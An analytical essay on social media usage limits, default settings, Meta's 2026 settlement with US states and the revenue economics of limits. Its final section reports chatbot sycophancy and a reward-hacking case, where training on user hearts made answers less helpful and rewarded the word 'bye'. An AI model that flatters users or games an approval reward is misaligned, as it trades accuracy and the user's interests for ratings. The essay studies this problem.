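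TikTok's 60-minute prompt also appears outside the ranked feed, so it avoids the problem with the sleep reminders, but it did little because users could dismiss it in seconds. To limit use reliably, a platform needs a rule that the algorithm can't override and users can't override on impulse, such as Douyin's 40-minute limit. However, such a rule cuts off a teenager halfway through a chemistry lesson as well as one who can't stop scrolling.

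Even a strict cap limits only what it counts. A platform allowed only three push notifications can send more emails, and one limited to 40 minutes of a teenager's day can show more gripping videos in that time. If the goal is to protect sleep, a cap on late-night minutes leaves the platform fewer workarounds than a cap on notifications.

A limit also has to last. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a problem it calls "replay", in which a platform penalizes a type of content after it causes harm and then lets the penalty expire. When similar conditions return, the algorithm can promote the same content again, because nothing else about the system has changed. To test for this, the paper proposes exposing the system to the content, waiting for the penalty to wear off, and then recreating the original conditions without further training. It also proposes storing a record of past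 harm in the part of the platform that controls how content spreads, so that the same material spreads less easily the second time.

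## Optional and legally required limits

Douyin's 40-minute limit applies whether or not a teenager wants it. Most limits on American platforms are settings that users can change, but few people change the defaults. Companies have sometimes left protective settings off by default because turning them on would reduce use. Governments have begun to require some of these limits, although several of the new rules only require platforms to offer an option.

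### Instagram's hidden like counts

In April 2019 Instagram announced a test in which people could see like counts on their own posts but not on anyone else's. Adam Mosseri said the aim was to make Instagram less of a competition, particularly for young people, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. The project, called Daisy internally, didn't change how Instagram ranked posts. But it provides unusually good evidence about defaults, because Instagram measured how many people hid like counts both when they had to opt in and when hiding them was the default.

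*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper based on leaked company documents, describes the results. Users cared less about likes and noticed benefits for themselves and for others. One was pleased that nobody else would know when a post got few likes. But users found it harder to tell which posts were popular, and some had used like counts to decide what was worth reading.

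Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0% in the test, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. Over two weeks in December, people saw about as many ads in their feeds as before but clicked on 0.9% fewer, so the loss probably came from people responding less to ads rather than seeing fewer of them. Facebook ran a smaller test in Australia, where the margin of error for revenue was 2.3 percentage points, too wide to show whether the change reduced revenue.

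Staff recommended against hiding likes on Facebook, where older users had never worried much about them. They tentatively recommended doing so on Instagram, citing the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics, but called the decision "a judgment call". Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

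In May 2021, Instagram gave users the option to hide like counts. Meta's *Giving People More Control on Instagram and Facebook* (2021) explained that some people had found hidden counts beneficial and others annoying. Mosseri told reporters that hiding likes had changed people's feelings and their use of Instagram much less than the company expected.

According to court filings, however, Meta's researchers recommended hiding likes by default, and state lawyers allege that the company refused partly because doing so would reduce revenue and long-term retention. The 2% result is consistent with both accounts of the benefits, since an effect can be detectable and still smaller than people hoped. It doesn't show how much the expected losses influenced the decision.

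### How much the default changed

Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document from 2021 that compares two defaults for hiding like counts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did, compared with 35% who left it on when it was the default, almost 50 times as many.

If the two groups were similar, users fell into three types. Fewer than 1% wanted hidden counts enough to find the setting, and 65% wanted visible counts enough to bring them back. The remaining 34% kept whichever default Instagram gave them. Some may have had no preference, while others may not have known they could change the setting.

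The default therefore mattered a great deal, but it didn't override most people's wishes. A company might conclude from the 0.72% alone that hardly anyone wanted the feature, and a critic who looked only at the 35% might overlook the much larger number who rejected it.

The default also determines how much of the benefit remains. Suppose the 2% reduction in negative comparison came from hiding everyone's counts, and that everyone benefits equally. If 35% keep the counts hidden, negative comparison falls by 0.7% across all users. If only 0.72% choose to hide them, it falls by 0.014%. People who choose to hide them may benefit more than average, but even if they benefit ten times as much, the overall reduction is only 0.14%.

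If revenue also falls in proportion to the number of people with hidden counts, the 1% loss shrinks to 0.35% with the protective default and to 0.007% with the optional setting. Making a limit optional therefore resembles adding noise to a ranking in the simple model, since it reduces the benefit and the revenue loss together. An optional limit is more efficient than noise only if the people who choose it are the ones who need it most.

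Some of the benefit also depends on other people's choices. The user who no longer worried about a flop was relieved because nobody else could see the count. When hiding is optional, people can still hide the count on their own posts, but a teenager who does so when most friends don't might seem to be hiding a bad result. Hiding the counts by default would avoid this problem.

Platforms can get more people to use optional settings without changing the default, for example by prompting them or placing a control beside each post. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found that such measures could raise participation as much as tenfold, but a tenfold increase from 0.72% would still bring it to only about 7%.

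### "Take a Break" and "Quiet Mode"

In December 2021 Instagram launched Take a Break, which suggests a pause after a user has been scrolling for a set time. Adam Mosseri, Instagram's head, wrote at the time that more than 90% of teenagers who turned the reminders on kept them on, but he didn't mention how few had turned them on. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that at a trial in August 2026, lawyers for several US states showed the jury a document that put use among teenagers at 1.8%. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* adds that adoption of Quiet Mode, which silences late-night notifications, reached 8.7%.

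George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, told the jury his team had found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned on Take a Break and then took the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default, jury told*. This is lower than the 1.8% figure probably because the 1.8% includes everyone who enabled the reminder, even if they ignored it. If both figures describe roughly the same period, about 18 of every 1,000 teenagers enabled Take a Break and fewer than two of them took a break.

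Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the feature on automatically for younger teenagers, but didn't get approval. He testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", referring to how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). He also described a fear that if a default caused a large drop, several levels of managers would have to explain it to their superiors. According to SBS, leadership also refused to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, and Volichenko said such defaults would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement.

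Volichenko testified under subpoena and had left Meta because he disagreed with its values, but his account wasn't one-sided. Under cross-examination, he agreed that even the low usage rate represented hundreds of thousands of teenagers. When asked whether an announcement about the tool was a sham, he said it was accurate and that the team had reached its goal, though he considered the goal too modest.

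In response, Mosseri acknowledged that the reminders had helped much less than Instagram hoped, and argued that the company needed many features because no single one would solve the problem. He said that the early figures were "entirely moot" because Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers in 2024. He also said, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), "Most teens didn't want it."

The low usage rate is weak evidence for that last claim. Volichenko testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find in the app, and the test of hidden likes showed that many people may accept a feature they would never look for. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, compared optional protections to an airbag that drivers have to turn on for every trip. The comparison fits people who would welcome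 the protection, but most Instagram users brought their like counts back, and few drivers would switch off an airbag.

Mosseri is right that the 2024 change largely solved low adoption. In 2025 Meta reported that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 kept their accounts' default restrictions, which include Take a Break. But teenagers under 16 need a parent's consent to turn these off, so the figure doesn't show how many want them.

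| Setting | Use when optional | Use when on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | 0.72% | 35% |
| Take a Break, teenagers | 1.8% | 97% of ages 13–15 kept all default restrictions, with parental consent needed to remove them |
| Quiet Mode | 8.7% | No separate figure |

High adoption also doesn't mean that people take breaks. Among teenagers who had chosen the reminder, roughly one in 11 seems to have followed it. Those who receive it by default are probably less motivated, so the share who take a break may well be smaller. Judging the 2024 change would require Meta to publish how much time teenagers spent on Instagram with and without the default reminder.

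The testimony also suggests a reason to be careful with companies' evidence about how much limits reduce use. If executives keep a limit optional because they expect that making it the default would reduce use, the limits that companies adopt voluntarily will tend to be those with little effect on use. A regulator can't assume that a stricter version would have an equally small effect.

### A legal right to leave the personalized feed

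Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. A time-ordered feed of followed accounts is one way to comply. Article 27 requires platforms to make such choices directly and easily accessible, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative designs, often called dark patterns. None of these articles requires platforms to make the non-profiled feed the default.

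A platform can weaken this right without removing the option. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app, and sometimes when they moved between its sections. The non-profiled version also lacked some of the usual functions. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta and asked for a quick ruling because a Dutch election was approaching.

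On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had to make the option of a non-profiled feed easy to find and keep it on until the user changed it. The court rejected the idea that users deliberately choose the profiled feed again when they move to another section of an app. It said that having to repeat the choice leads to "choice fatigue".

Suppose that people who prefer the non-profiled feed have a 10% chance of giving up each time the app resets their choice. Only 35% of them would still be switching back after ten resets, and only 4% after 30. Anyone who counted the feed's users at that point could badly underestimate how many people wanted it.

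The court gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a maximum penalty of €5 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*. Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. That goes too far, since lawyers often make alternative arguments, but Meta did overestimate the time it needed. It made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and ten weeks after the election.

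An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had withdrawn its substantive objections just before the hearing and contested only procedural points, including whether the case was urgent. In May, Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. If it wins, Dutch users may return to the version that people elsewhere in the EU still have.

In August 2025, two years after the largest platforms had to start complying, the European Commission invited bids for research that would help show, among other things, how often people use this right to switch to a non-profiled feed. Fabbri also ends by asking whether users will take advantage of greater control. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of its algorithmic feed. This gives only a rough idea of how many people would use the right, because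 the range is wide and may not apply to Instagram, where recommended videos matter more.

The Dutch ruling makes it possible to measure how much it matters that a user's choice of feed lasts. Meta could compare how many people used the non-profiled feed in the Netherlands and in Belgium before and after January 2026. About 4% of Dutch users also kept the old design until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to technical problems. If Meta chose those users at random, they can serve as a control group.

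In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta hadn't adequately assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalized recommendations that encourage people to keep scrolling. A company could fully comply with Article 38 by offering a feed not based on profiling and still face this complaint, because most of its users might never switch to that feed.

### Opt-out rules in China and plans in Australia

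China introduced a similar opt-out before the EU did. Since March 2022 its rules on recommendation algorithms have required services to offer either an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Under these rules, as under Article 38, personalized ranking stays on unless the user opts out.

Australia may go further in a planned duty-of-care law, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to their users. Reports differ on the plan for feeds. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, wrote in September that the government wanted to make algorithms opt-in, with time-ordered feeds as the default. Constantin's report on Mosseri's response described a law that would require platforms to prompt people to turn ranking off.

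Whether the law requires a new default or only an optional setting could matter more than anything else in it. In the examples above, prompts and better placement increased the use of a setting up to tenfold, while a new default increased it almost fiftyfold. A default may have less effect on feeds than on like counts, though, because people who lose personalized ranking notice the change in everything they see, so more of them might switch back from a time-ordered feed.

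The law was still a plan in September 2026 and has no results yet. Australia has banned social media for children under 16 since December 2025, so the rule on feeds would mostly affect older teenagers and adults. Evidence from young teenagers' accounts in other countries may therefore be a poor guide to the rule's effects.

### Meta's settlement with the US states

Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, just over a week after the trial began and a day after Volichenko finished testifying. It denied wrongdoing, and the agreement needed a court's approval.

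Reported sizes of the payment differ mainly because the reports count different things. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion, and adds that Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) gives a combined total of about $18 billion. About $12.7 billion of that is guaranteed, in installments over ten years. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also includes Snap among the rivals that must accept equivalent terms for that part to be paid.

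The settlement covers users under 18 and combines limits of very different strength.

| Limit | What it does | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | On, and only a parent can lift it |
| Night block | No access to feeds or posting from midnight to 6 a.m. | On, and only a parent can lift it |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | On |
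| Pause prompts | After every 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in a day | On |
| Like counts | Hidden on all posts | On |
| Autoplay | Videos no longer start by themselves | Off unless a teenager or parent chooses it |
| Feed without personalized recommendations | Replaces the algorithmic feed | Off unless a teenager or parent chooses it |

The time limit and night block are much stronger than a reminder because a teenager can't dismiss them alone. TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could bypass with a passcode, reduced their average use by only 1.4%. The effect of Meta's limit will depend partly on how many parents lift it and how many teenagers Meta mistakes for adults. According to Bansal and Hendrix, Meta has a year to develop a system that distinguishes children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required accuracy.

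The two-hour limit also excludes messaging and long-form video, according to The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). A teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram, including 40 minutes on messages, would therefore lose only 20 minutes. Excluding messages makes sense if the main concern is endless scrolling, but teenagers could switch from short videos to long ones.

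Hiding like counts may have less effect than some descriptions suggest. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the change as a ban on showing like counts to users under 18, while Meta and JURIST say the counts will be hidden by default. If teenagers can turn the counts back on themselves and behave like the users in Meta's earlier test, about two-thirds will do so. If they need a parent's permission, far more will probably leave the counts hidden.

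### Terms that depend on rivals

Some of the limits will become stricter if rivals join. The night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both it and the time limit will last ten years instead of five. Most of the other terms already last ten years. Meta wants YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same rules, arguing that teenagers move to another app when one restricts them.

The stricter time limit may still allow some teenagers two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. California's announcement says that the limit would drop to one hour a day, but Meta describes it as one hour per app. If the two apps count separately, a teenager could spend an hour on each. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose up to an hour a day.

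### The new feed for teenagers

The settlement leaves the personalized feed on by default, although it is the part of the platforms that most directly predicts what will hold a teenager's attention. Instagram announced that, from December 2026, teenagers in the United States would be able to set their home feed, their Reels feed or both to show only posts from accounts they follow, newest first (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). They could still visit the algorithmic version.

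This option avoids some of the problems in the Dutch case, because teenagers can make the new feed their default and Meta has agreed to remind them about it periodically. Still, the low use of other optional settings suggests that most won't choose it. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can choose it for the teenager, but the effect depends on what share of parents set up supervision. At the trial, Mosseri couldn't recall whether Meta had ever disclosed that share.

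Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which sues technology companies, criticized the settlement for relying too much on parents and leaving the default algorithm in place. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out that it also doesn't address infinite scroll. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance was more positive, and said young people had wanted such protections for years. Both views can be right if a minority of teenagers strongly want a different feed and most would never look for one.

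### Checking whether the limits work

As of early December 2026, Instagram had announced the new feed but not launched it, so there were no results to assess. It planned to launch the feed later that month and other protections in 2027. An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to its data, systems and staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it.

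However, a platform can comply with the limits without the limits helping teenagers. An auditor could confirm that every teenager has the option of a time-ordered feed even if only 1% use it. To find out whether the limits help, researchers would need to know how many teenagers keep each limit on, how their total screen time changes and whether they sleep better.

The public may see little of this evidence. JURIST reports that summaries of the auditor's findings will be public, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential. Meta has also agreed to share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent, and teenagers who consent may differ from those who hide their use from parents or researchers.

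Researchers may be able to compare teenagers with and without the limits, because Meta says the protections apply in participating states and territories, and its list of participating states doesn't include Florida or New Mexico. New Mexico is a poor comparison because a judge there separately ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address teenagers' mental health. If Meta doesn't extend the limits to Florida, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and total screen time, including time on apps the settlement doesn't cover, between Florida and neighboring Georgia and Alabama.

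## Effects on revenue and competition

Meta's staff worried that protective defaults would reduce engagement. But platforms earn most of their money from advertisers, so when use falls, revenue can fall by a smaller or larger percentage. The loss of revenue also depends on whether rival platforms adopt the same limit.

### From time to revenue

A platform's advertising revenue is the product of four quantities:

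revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) uses a profit model with the same structure, plus a term for subscriptions. Advertising brings in over 97% of Meta's revenue, so the four quantities account for nearly all of it.

In this invented example, a limit reduces time by 5% but revenue by only 1.6%.

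| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 million | 100 million | 0 |
| Minutes per user | 40 | 38 | −5% |
| Ads per minute | 1.5 | 1.53 | +2% |
| Price per ad | $0.00400 | $0.00406 | +1.5% |
| Revenue per day | $24.0 million | $23.6 million | −1.6% |

Ads per minute might rise because the lost minutes had mostly been spent on long videos, which carry fewer ads than a feed that people scroll through. In Facebook's 2018 test without ranking, people saw more ads even though they probably spent less time on the site. The price of each ad might rise because advertisers buy ads at auction, and there are now fewer places to show them.

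Revenue can also fall when time doesn't, as it did when Instagram hid like counts and people clicked on fewer ads.

A small test can't measure the change in ad prices. If a platform tries a limit on 1% of its users, the total supply of ads hardly changes, so advertisers keep bidding as before. The test in the example would have shown a revenue loss of 3.1%, about twice the loss after a full launch.

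The effect on revenue also depends on which users a platform loses. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook earned $26.76 from the average user in the United States and Canada, compared with $6.18 from the average user worldwide. Ad prices can also change at different rates in different regions. PPC Land reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Meta's average price per ad rose 20% in the United States and Canada and 1% in the Asia-Pacific region.

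Outsiders can see only part of this calculation. Meta publishes its number of daily users and the growth in ads shown and in the average price per ad. But it doesn't report time per user, as Social Media Today points out, so outsiders can't calculate ads per minute. Of the limits described so far, only Instagram's hidden like counts have a public estimate of lost revenue, which comes from leaked documents.

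### Facebook's results in 2018

Facebook is the best-known case of a company telling investors that people would use its product less. Its shares fell 4.5% on 12 January 2018, the day after Mark Zuckerberg announced the ranking based on meaningful social interactions. On 31 January he said that changes in the previous quarter, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, which was roughly 5%, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

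The shares rose about 3% the next day because Facebook had also reported excellent revenue. The table uses the company's quarterly results to show growth over the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Ad revenue | Daily users | Ads shown | Price per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | +48% | +14% | +4% | +43% |
| Q1 2018 | +50% | +13% | +8% | +39% |
| Q2 2018 | +42% | +11% | +21% | +17% |
| Q3 2018 | +33% | +9% | +25% | +7% |
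| Q4 2018 | +30% | +9% | +34% | −2% |

In the last quarter of 2017, the number of ads per daily user fell by about 9%, but a 43% rise in the price per ad more than made up for it. The 9% figure is rough because it counts Instagram's ads but not its users. The 5% cut in time spent on Facebook can explain very little of the price rise. Advertisers wanted to spend much more on Facebook, and the company had been warning since 2016 that it was running out of room for extra ads in the feed.

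Such fast growth could also have hidden a loss. If revenue fell in proportion to time spent, the cut cost Facebook nearly $700 million that quarter, and ad revenue would otherwise have grown by 56% instead of 48%. If scarcity pushed up ad prices, the loss was smaller. The published results don't show what would have happened without the change, so nobody can tell from them how much Facebook lost.

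The share price is even harder to interpret. On 26 July 2018 Facebook lost 19% of its value, about $119 billion, after its finance chief, David Wehner, forecast much slower revenue growth. He blamed exchange rates, new privacy choices for users and a shift toward Stories, a format that earned less per ad. Facebook was also spending heavily on safety after news broke in March that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users.

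Growth in the number of ads shown sped up from 8% to 34% during the year, while ad prices stopped rising. If the drop in time spent had caused the slowdown, the number of ads should have grown more slowly. Growth on Instagram may have masked a decline on Facebook, but the pattern fits Wehner's explanation about Stories better than a shortage of time.

Over the whole year, revenue rose 37% to $55.8 billion, daily users reached 1.52 billion, and the shares fell 26%. The revenue and share price mostly reflect factors other than the ranking change, so neither is good evidence for or against it.

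### Can more ads make up for less time?

A platform whose users spend less time on it could show them more ads. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react to ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested that reaction with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most ads for one group and replaced another group's ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group.

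About 13% of the items in an ordinary Facebook feed were ads. Hiding 82% of them increased active time by only 6% over six weeks, and the effect didn't grow over 19 weeks. The implied elasticity is below 0.1, so 1% more ads would reduce active time by less than 0.1%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite a nine-year Facebook experiment, reported by Erik Brynjolfsson and others in 2025, that found an elasticity of 0.094.

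With that elasticity, a platform could offset a 5% drop in the time users spend on it by showing 5.8% more ads per minute. On Facebook, this would mean raising the number of ads in every 100 items from 13 to just under 14. The extra ads would reduce users' time by only another 0.5%.

But if Facebook could add more ads with so little loss, it would probably have done so already. The elasticity measures only the effect on people's time. More ads can also lower the price of each one, because the extra slots go to advertisers who bid less and people may pay less attention to each ad.

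Google measured this loss of attention on its search pages. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call it "ads blindness" and the opposite change "ads sightedness". To detect these changes, they showed an altered set of ads to two groups of users, one that stayed the same throughout and one that was redrawn each day. Both groups saw the same kind of ads on any given day, so a difference in how often they clicked came from what the first group had learned on earlier days.

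Research used by Google found that people learn from the quality of the ads they see and click on. After seeing irrelevant ads or visiting disappointing websites, they click less on later ads, including good ones. Google used these results to give quality more weight in its ad auction and to halve the number of ads on mobile search pages. It estimated that the change would increase long-run revenue because people would click more on the remaining ads.

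Google could have rejected the same change after an ordinary launch test. In a hypothetical case, if showing fewer ads immediately cut clicks by 4%, and people later became 6% more likely to click on the ads they saw, total clicks would end up 1.8% higher than before. A two-week test would measure most of the loss but little of the gain. Google's result may apply less to social media, where people aren't usually looking for something to buy.

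A short test can also understate how much a change reduces use of a product. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) describes an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, that assigned almost 35 million listeners to one of nine amounts of advertising for 21 months. One more ad per hour reduced listening by about 2% in the long run, three times the effect a month-long test would have shown.

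Even the full effect doesn't by itself make extra ads unprofitable. If Pandora goes from four ads an hour to five, a 25% increase, listening falls by 2%, so a listener still hears 22.5% more ads in total. Pandora also earned income from listeners who bought ad-free subscriptions to escape the ads.

Unlike Pandora's listeners, Facebook users don't seem to become more sensitive to ads over time. Their estimated sensitivity is about as small over nine years as over six weeks. People can scroll past an ad in a feed in a second, but they have to sit through a radio ad.

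Facebook users reacted more to poorly matched ads than to the number of ads. Among users shown ads meant for other people, clicks on ads fell sharply, and active time fell by 13% in the long run. The drop in active time is surprising, because removing nearly all ads barely attracted people. The 13% may be too high, since the broader index of engagement fell by only 0.03 SD and up to half of the participants had left by the end. If active time did fall, though, weakening the system that matches ads to people reduces a platform's revenue by lowering both the price of each ad and the time people spend on the platform.

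In simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, about 17% of users paid for an ad-free version when it was offered, but the platform's overall results hardly changed. This suggests that platforms have little to gain from switching to subscriptions, so a company that accepts a limit on its ranking can't expect them to replace much of the lost advertising revenue.

### Where the time goes

Losing users' time is a bigger threat to a company if they spend it with a competitor instead. Some of the lost time seems to have gone to competitors in Meta's 2020 experiment, as Klepper reported, and in TipTop's test of random posts.

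By contrast, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found little sign that people moved between Facebook and its competitors when the ads they saw changed. The difference may be due to the size of the change. Losing personalized recommendations affects nearly everything in a feed, while ads make up only about an eighth of it. Their extension also ran only in desktop browsers, so it would have missed people who switched to TikTok on their phones.

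When users leave a platform, the effect on the company depends on where they go as well as how many leave. Meta still earns advertising money from a teenager who leaves Facebook for Instagram. If the teenager goes to TikTok instead, a competitor gets that money and more data for its own recommendations, and the teenager's friends have another reason to switch.

### Acting alone and acting together

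Suppose three platforms each get 60 minutes a day from the average user. If one platform adopts a limit, the average user spends 10 fewer minutes a day on it, and instead spends 6 of those minutes on other activities and 2 on each of the other platforms.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Only A adopts it | 50 | 62 | 62 | 174 |
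| A and B adopt it | 52 | 52 | 64 | 168 |
| All three adopt it | 54 | 54 | 54 | 162 |

Platform A loses 10 minutes of use if it acts alone and 6 if all three platforms act together, which also cuts people's total screen time by three times as much. Ad prices should also rise further when all three act, offsetting more of the lost revenue, because advertisers have fewer alternatives. If only A acts, they can move their money to B and C, which then have more time to sell.

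Each platform is still better off refusing to join, whatever the others do. C has 64 minutes if it refuses and 54 if it joins. Even if all three join, each has fewer minutes to sell than without the limit. An agreement therefore reduces the companies' losses from the limit, but they still need another reason to accept it, such as a lawsuit or a law.

This applies only to limits that make a product less attractive. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos eventually increased watch time, so being the only company to do it would not have put YouTube at a disadvantage. A competitor that kept recommending such videos would have lost users.

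### Why Meta wants its rivals to join

Meta says it asked YouTube and TikTok to adopt its limits because restricted teenagers switch apps. The evidence of people changing platforms gives this argument some support, but it doesn't show how many teenagers would switch.

Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, points to a commercial reason for Meta to want the same limits on its competitors. If the limits make Meta's apps less profitable, Meta would otherwise bear that cost alone. Bansal and Hendrix report that James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta's attempt to shift the whole industry toward strict controls on children's use "might work".

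Social Media Today suggests that shared limits would hurt Meta's competitors more than Meta. It cites unofficial estimates of average daily use of 97 minutes on TikTok, 85 on YouTube, 73 on Instagram and 67 on Facebook. Under a one-hour limit on each app, a teenager with these habits would lose 37 minutes on TikTok, 25 on YouTube, 13 on Instagram and 7 on Facebook. Meta would lose 20 minutes, the same as under the combined two-hour limit it has already accepted for its two apps.

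These estimates cover users of all ages, and none of the platforms has confirmed them. Many American teenagers rarely open Facebook, and for them the stricter limit would cost Meta more than the current one. The limits on YouTube would also matter less if they exempted long videos, as the limits on Meta's apps do. The estimates make the theory plausible, but they don't show that Meta planned it.

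Meta is publicly asking for its competitors to join, which complicates the theory, because only if they join would Meta have to pay an extra $5.3 billion and accept tighter limits itself. It may value restrictions on its competitors that highly, expect them to refuse and look bad, or just want to be seen to care about teenagers. Meta could afford the extra payment, which at about $530 million a year would be less than 0.3% of its 2025 revenue of $200 billion.

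### What Meta told investors about the cost

On the day of the settlement, Meta told investors to expect a legal charge of about $10 billion and left its other forecasts unchanged. In October it reported a charge of $9.89 billion. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), the charge cut quarterly operating income from $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion. Revenue was $64.6 billion, above the $61–64 billion that Meta (2026) had forecast in July.

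News reports differed on whether Meta's profit beat expectations or fell far short, depending on whether they counted a legal charge. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, compared analysts' forecasts with earnings of $7.40 a share, which exclude the charge. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) included it and put profit almost 50% below expectations. Investors seem to have cared more about the underlying business than the charge, since the shares rose about 6.7% after hours (정, 2026, *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*).

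None of this shows what the limits themselves will cost. The quarter ended on 30 September, before the new feed for teenagers and several other protections were due, so the unchanged forecasts covered a period when teenagers could mostly use the apps as before. Meta's fourth-quarter forecast of $73–76 billion doesn't show the cost either, for the same reason.

Rossini estimates that the settlement will cost about 1% of Meta's revenue over ten years, but this covers only the payments, not any lost revenue. If American teenagers bring in 3% of Meta's revenue and the limits reduce their time by a fifth, with no change in ads per minute or prices, revenue would fall by 0.6%, or $1.2 billion a year at its 2025 level. The guaranteed payments average about $1.27 billion a year, so the limits could cost Meta nearly as much as the payments. The 3% and the fifth are guesses, and Meta doesn't publish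 the actual figures.

By settling, Meta also avoided the risk of the penalties the states had argued for, which Rossini reports could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The settlement doesn't resolve similar claims against Meta by thousands of people. In one of these cases, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.2 million against the company, which is appealing. If the limits make future claims less likely to succeed, they could save Meta more than they cost it in advertising revenue.

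A loss of 0.6% would be almost impossible to see in Meta's results. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of ads it showed rose 10% and the average price rose 14%, while daily users rose 3%. Ads per user therefore grew about 7% in a year, more than ten times the loss in the example. Meta would need to publish its revenue from teenagers with and without the limits to show their effect.

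## Chatbots trained on user approval

The AI system most like an engagement-ranked feed is a chatbot trained on users' ratings. The chatbot writes its own answers instead of selecting other people's posts, but like a feed, it can end up favoring what people like in the moment over what helps them later. In chatbots, the result is often sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when that makes the answers less accurate.

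### How a rating becomes a training reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a language model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

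The weights on these signals resemble those in a feed's value function. A feed applies its weights each time someone opens the app, but a chatbot's developer applies them during training, where they change the model that writes all later answers.

Meta tested one such signal on its chatbot, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users could put a heart on an answer, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

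| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score in offline tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. With the highest weight, it also began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, which no company trying to maximize time spent would want. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and training rewarded the word itself.

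The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, and it came with a 16% drop in the average helpfulness score. Han and colleagues preferred the version with the lower weight.

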